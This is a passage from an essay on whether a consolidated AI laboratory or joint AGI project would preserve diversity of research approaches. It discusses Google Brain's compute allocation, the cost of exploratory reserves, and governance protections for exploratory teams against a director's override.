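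The industry may therefore lose less diversity than any one company does. The founders can still pursue their ideas, and Google will share in the profit if Discovery Loop succeeds. A consolidated laboratory could imitate this by funding small outside groups, but if it also controlled nearly all the chips, those groups would depend on the same leaders who had turned them down.

### What concentration achieved

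The opposing case starts with Google's history. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and Goldman recounts that most observers considered the company the world leader in AI research until late 2022. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT first. The newsletter essay *Google* attributes this to how the companies were organized. DeepMind's researchers worked in teams of two or three, and one of them recalls that a 50-person project was unheard of before the work on language models. OpenAI had organized itself to build and scale large systems.

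David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before he helped lead Google Brain, blames Google's failure to make GPT-3 on the way Brain divided its chips. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a summary of a podcast with him, describes an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace" where researchers spent credits on computing time. By Luan's account, anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. A quota that gives everyone a small share can therefore make it impossible to test an idea that works only at large scale.

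Pichai has also said that Google started late because it didn't think its chatbot was good enough to release, so OpenAI's lead came partly from its willingness to release an imperfect product. OpenAI had also explored several directions before concentrating on one. In 2018 it was working on robotics and video games when a small group led by Alec Radford trained the first GPT model. The approach OpenAI scaled up therefore combined a design from Google's looser organization with one of its own side projects.

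Tworek, despite his complaints about conformity, praises Anthropic for achieving so much with less computing power, a smaller team and a clear focus. McGrew argues that researchers have already made the breakthroughs AGI requires. If so, most of the remaining work is exploitation, and a laboratory that reserves chips for new designs is wasting them. Tworek thinks continual learning is still missing, in which case a laboratory that funds only the current design will eventually stall. Language models' rapid progress supports McGrew's view so far, but it doesn't show how well the untested designs would have done with the same resources.

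### When diversity is worth its cost

A lot depends on how much computing power a fair test takes. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example has 100 units of computing power and five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success.

| Cost of a fair test | Approaches the laboratory can test | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 5 | 67% |
| 50 units | 2 | 36% |
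| 100 units | 1 | 20% |

If a fair test requires 50 units of resources and the laboratory gives each approach 20, it learns nothing about any of them. Luan made essentially this complaint about Google Brain. Diversity takes the fewest resources to maintain when small experiments are informative, as they are for transformers because performance improves predictably with scale. Researchers can't assume the same for an unfamiliar design, which may need a larger trial for a fair judgment.

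Reserving computing power for exploratory work also delays the main approach. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every year and its progress depends on nothing else, reserving 10% puts the main approach about 1.8 months behind, and reserving 20% puts it about 3.9 months behind. A 10% chance of finding a method that saves two years would justify the 10% reserve, since it would save 2.4 months on average. Nobody knows the true probability, but the delay is certain and comes first, and a leader whose competitor releases a new model every few months will feel it immediately.

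A consolidated laboratory with no close competitor would lose less from a two-month delay than OpenAI does now. It would lose more by dropping a good approach, because nobody else would be working on it. Diversity should therefore be worth more to such a laboratory than to any present company. But if a government creates the laboratory to beat another country, the laboratory's leaders will feel at least as much pressure as today's executives do.

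### Rival teams in proposals for a joint project

Published plans for a joint project mostly concern who should control it, how to secure it and how to share its benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. It would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states. None of these features requires it to pursue more than one approach, and the ban on development elsewhere would leave it without rivals.

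Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider a narrower question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024). They compare how one project and several would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. They tentatively oppose merging, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. Their argument concerns checks on power, but rival teams with separate leaders could also contribute to research diversity.

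A 2025 blueprint for a "CERN for AI" from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, takes ideas from ARPA, the US defense research agency now called DARPA, whose program managers run their own portfolios of risky projects. Giving managers their own portfolios spreads out the power to start projects, but it protects unpopular work only if the managers keep their budgets when the laboratory's leaders change priorities.

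CERN's own arrangement protects separate teams better than these plans' use of its name suggests. Most ATLAS and CMS scientists work for universities and institutes in many countries, which pay their salaries and contributed much of the money for the detectors. CERN's director therefore can't merge the two collaborations to finish sooner. A joint AI project could copy this by having different member states employ and equip different teams. Its security officers would probably object, because more institutions would hold its secrets.

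### Protections against a leader in a hurry

Suppose the director of a consolidated laboratory hears that a foreign project is six months ahead and wants every chip moved to the main approach by the end of the week. The table shows what would hinder the move under the simplest form of each protection.

| Protection | Who could override it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget within the laboratory | The director, at the next budget revision | The team, and outsiders if somebody leaks |
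| Fixed date for sharing results | Any leader who can see the results early | Possibly nobody |
| Reporting line to an outside board | Whoever can replace the board | The public, if members leave openly |
| Team leader with a fixed term | The director, by taking the team's staff and chips | The team, though a dismissal would be public |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The laboratory, by limiting their access | Outsiders, if the evaluators may publish |

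OpenAI's experience suggests how to write a stronger budget. The laboratory would promise the team a number of chip-hours each quarter on a stated generation of hardware, tie that number to its total computing capacity so that the team's share doesn't shrink as the laboratory grows, and publish what the team used. Someone other than the director should hold the money. A legislature or a group of member states could pay the team directly, so that the director would need their consent to take the funds. Separate funding would still achieve little if the laboratory owns the only data center and can put the team's jobs last in the queue.

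A disclosure date is the easiest protection to evade, because a director who has seen an early result can act on it without announcing anything. The muon g-2 collaboration kept its members from seeing their result early by leaving its secret clock setting with two people outside the experiment. An AI laboratory could similarly have an outside custodian hold the keys to each team's encrypted scores, with an exception for results that indicate danger. The director would have to ask for the keys, and the request would be recorded.

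In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to fire the chief executive. It reversed the decision within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and several members who had voted for the firing lost their seats. The board was overridden even though the dispute was public. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. An outside board is a stronger protection when it controls something the laboratory can't do without, such as its funding or its license to operate.

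A fixed term protects a person's job better than it protects their work. Leike resigned from OpenAI rather than being removed, after months in which, he said, his team was struggling for computing power. Even a long term set by law may not prevent a dismissal. FBI directors serve ten-year terms so that they don't depend on one president, but Donald Trump fired James Comey in his fourth year. A term would be more useful if it covered the whole team, so that the lab's director could not reassign its members or cut its computing power before the term ended.

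In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. The evaluators are meant to check safety, so protecting exploratory work would be an additional task. With access to the computing logs, they could report whether a team had received its promised share of computing, which OpenAI's staff could say in 2024 only anonymously or after resigning. They couldn't fund a neglected approach or stop a director from ending it. Both commitments are voluntary, and a company that dislikes a report could narrow the evaluators' access next time.

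In a secret government project, very few people might see an override, even if it is made openly. Under US law, the president has to approve each covert operation in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees in Congress, or in exceptional cases to a few congressional leaders. A similar rule could require a director who takes resources from a protected team to sign a statement of the reason and the amount, and send it to a cleared committee within two days.

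This would leave the director free to act in an emergency, because concentrating everything on the main approach is sometimes right. The committee could let the order expire after 90 days unless the director renewed it with new evidence. In the meantime, the team would need to keep its code, data and a few of its people so that it could be restored.
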